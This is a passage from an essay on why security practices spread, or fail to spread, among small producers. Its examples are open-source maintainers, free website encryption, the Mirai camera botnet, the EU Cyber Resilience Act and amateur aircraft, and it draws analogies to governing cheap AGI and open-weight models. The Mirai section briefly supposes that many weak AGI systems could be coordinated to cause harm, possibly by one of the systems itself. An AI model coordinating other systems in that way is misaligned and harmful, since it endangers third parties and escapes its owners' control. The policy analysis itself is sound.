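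The figure probably understates how careful they were. It covers time spent "responding to security issues", according to the full report, which is quoted in *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation* (Cloutier, 2021). A programmer who writes careful code and so has few security problems to respond to would score badly.

More recent figures are higher. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports on a 2024 survey by the company Tidelift, in which maintainers, the people who run open-source projects, said they spent 11% of their time on security. In 2021 they had said 4%. Tidelift sells a service that pays maintainers, so it has an interest in showing that pay improves security, but its comparison of paid and unpaid maintainers is still useful:

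| Security practice | Paid | Unpaid | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor sign-in | 76% | 68% | 8 |
| Automatic code analysis | 75% | 59% | 16 |
| Plan for disclosing security flaws | 66% | 43% | 23 |
| Signed releases | 50% | 28% | 22 |
| Review by more than one person | 53% | 27% | 26 |

Unpaid maintainers come closest to paid ones on two-factor sign-in, which requires more than a password to log in. During 2023, GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, made it compulsory for most people who contribute code. The other practices in the table take continuing effort and are usually the maintainer's own choice. Builds that other people can reproduce and verify are an exception to the pattern, because no major website requires them, yet paid and unpaid maintainers also differ by only eight points.

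Website encryption spread even further among small producers. Site owners used to pay for a certificate and install it by hand. In December 2015 the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began giving certificates away and automating their installation, and browsers later started to label unencrypted sites "not secure". The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over an encrypted connection rose from about 40% to about 80% in five years. Encryption was now free, and going without it put visitors off. Most site owners were probably no more worried about eavesdroppers than before.

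### Cameras with the same password

In September 2016 hackers used software called Mirai to take over cheap internet-connected devices, such as cameras and home routers, and flood websites with traffic. The first version broke in by trying just 64 well-known factory logins, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* puts the peak at 600,000 infected devices and concludes that beginners' techniques can threaten some of the best-defended targets if they capture enough weak machines. Many weak AGI systems with careless owners could likewise be dangerous together if somebody, or one of the systems, could coordinate them.

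The manufacturers had saved a little money by giving many devices the same password. Their customers had no reason to complain, because an infected camera usually kept working while the attack hit somebody else. As with chemical pollution, most of the harm fell on third parties, so the market did little to fix the problem.

Governments then took years to make better passwords compulsory. A Californian law that took effect in January 2020 requires each device to have its own password or make the user set a new one. Britain banned shared default passwords in April 2024. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers nearly all connected hardware and software, will apply in full only in December 2027, 11 years after Mirai. None of these laws fixes a camera bought in 2015. If AGI became cheap and open-weight models stayed only months behind the leaders, a legal minimum that took even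 four years would arrive after several generations of systems had spread.

The European law also shows how hard it is to reach small producers. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting. Yet *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026), which surveyed 843 people early that year, found that 66% knew little or nothing about the law, up from 62% a year before. Among respondents from small and medium-sized European firms, 51% did. Most respondents came through the Linux Foundation's network and similar communities, so software firms in general may know even less. Only 41% of manufacturers expected to comply fully by the deadline.

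The law largely exempts non-commercial open-source developers and puts the duties on companies that sell products containing their code. That could make the companies help secure that code, although 51% of manufacturers in Lawson's survey still waited for the original projects to fix security flaws. An equivalent AI law would make a firm that sold a retrained model responsible for testing it, but would not cover a hobbyist who gave the same model away.

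Automatic scanning doesn't depend on the producer's attitude, since anyone can scan public code. Lawson reports that almost five times as many security flaws were published across more than 14,000 open-source projects in early 2026 as a year earlier. She lists better scanning and AI tools among the likely causes. But volunteers who receive more reports don't have proportionally more time to deal with them. Automatic tests for misalignment would create a similar backlog, and a worse one if developers could detect a fault in a model but didn't know how to remove it.

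### Exceptions to the pattern

Across these industries, precautions usually spread further when somebody built them into the product or made them a condition of something people needed than when they relied on each producer's conviction. The Responsible Care studies contain two exceptions. Accidents fell while the scheme was voluntary, and compulsory certification then had no measurable further effect.

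Home-built aircraft also support the case for persuasion. AVweb's *Experimental Fatal Accident Rate Held Steady In 2025* reports that fatal accidents in experimental aircraft, most of which amateurs build, have declined for a decade even though flying hours have increased. There were 42 in fiscal 2025. The amateurs' association credits its training and advice. It has an interest in saying so, but the training was voluntary. Members still needed a pilot's licence and an official certificate for the aircraft, so the voluntary work added to a legal minimum.

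Members of Responsible Care and amateur aircraft builders could both be harmed by the accidents they were trying to prevent, and neither group doubted that such accidents happen. A plant manager has heard of Bhopal, and an amateur builder has probably read about a crash in a similar aircraft. Voluntary schemes like these are therefore most likely to help AGI builders who already accept the danger and want to know what to do about it.
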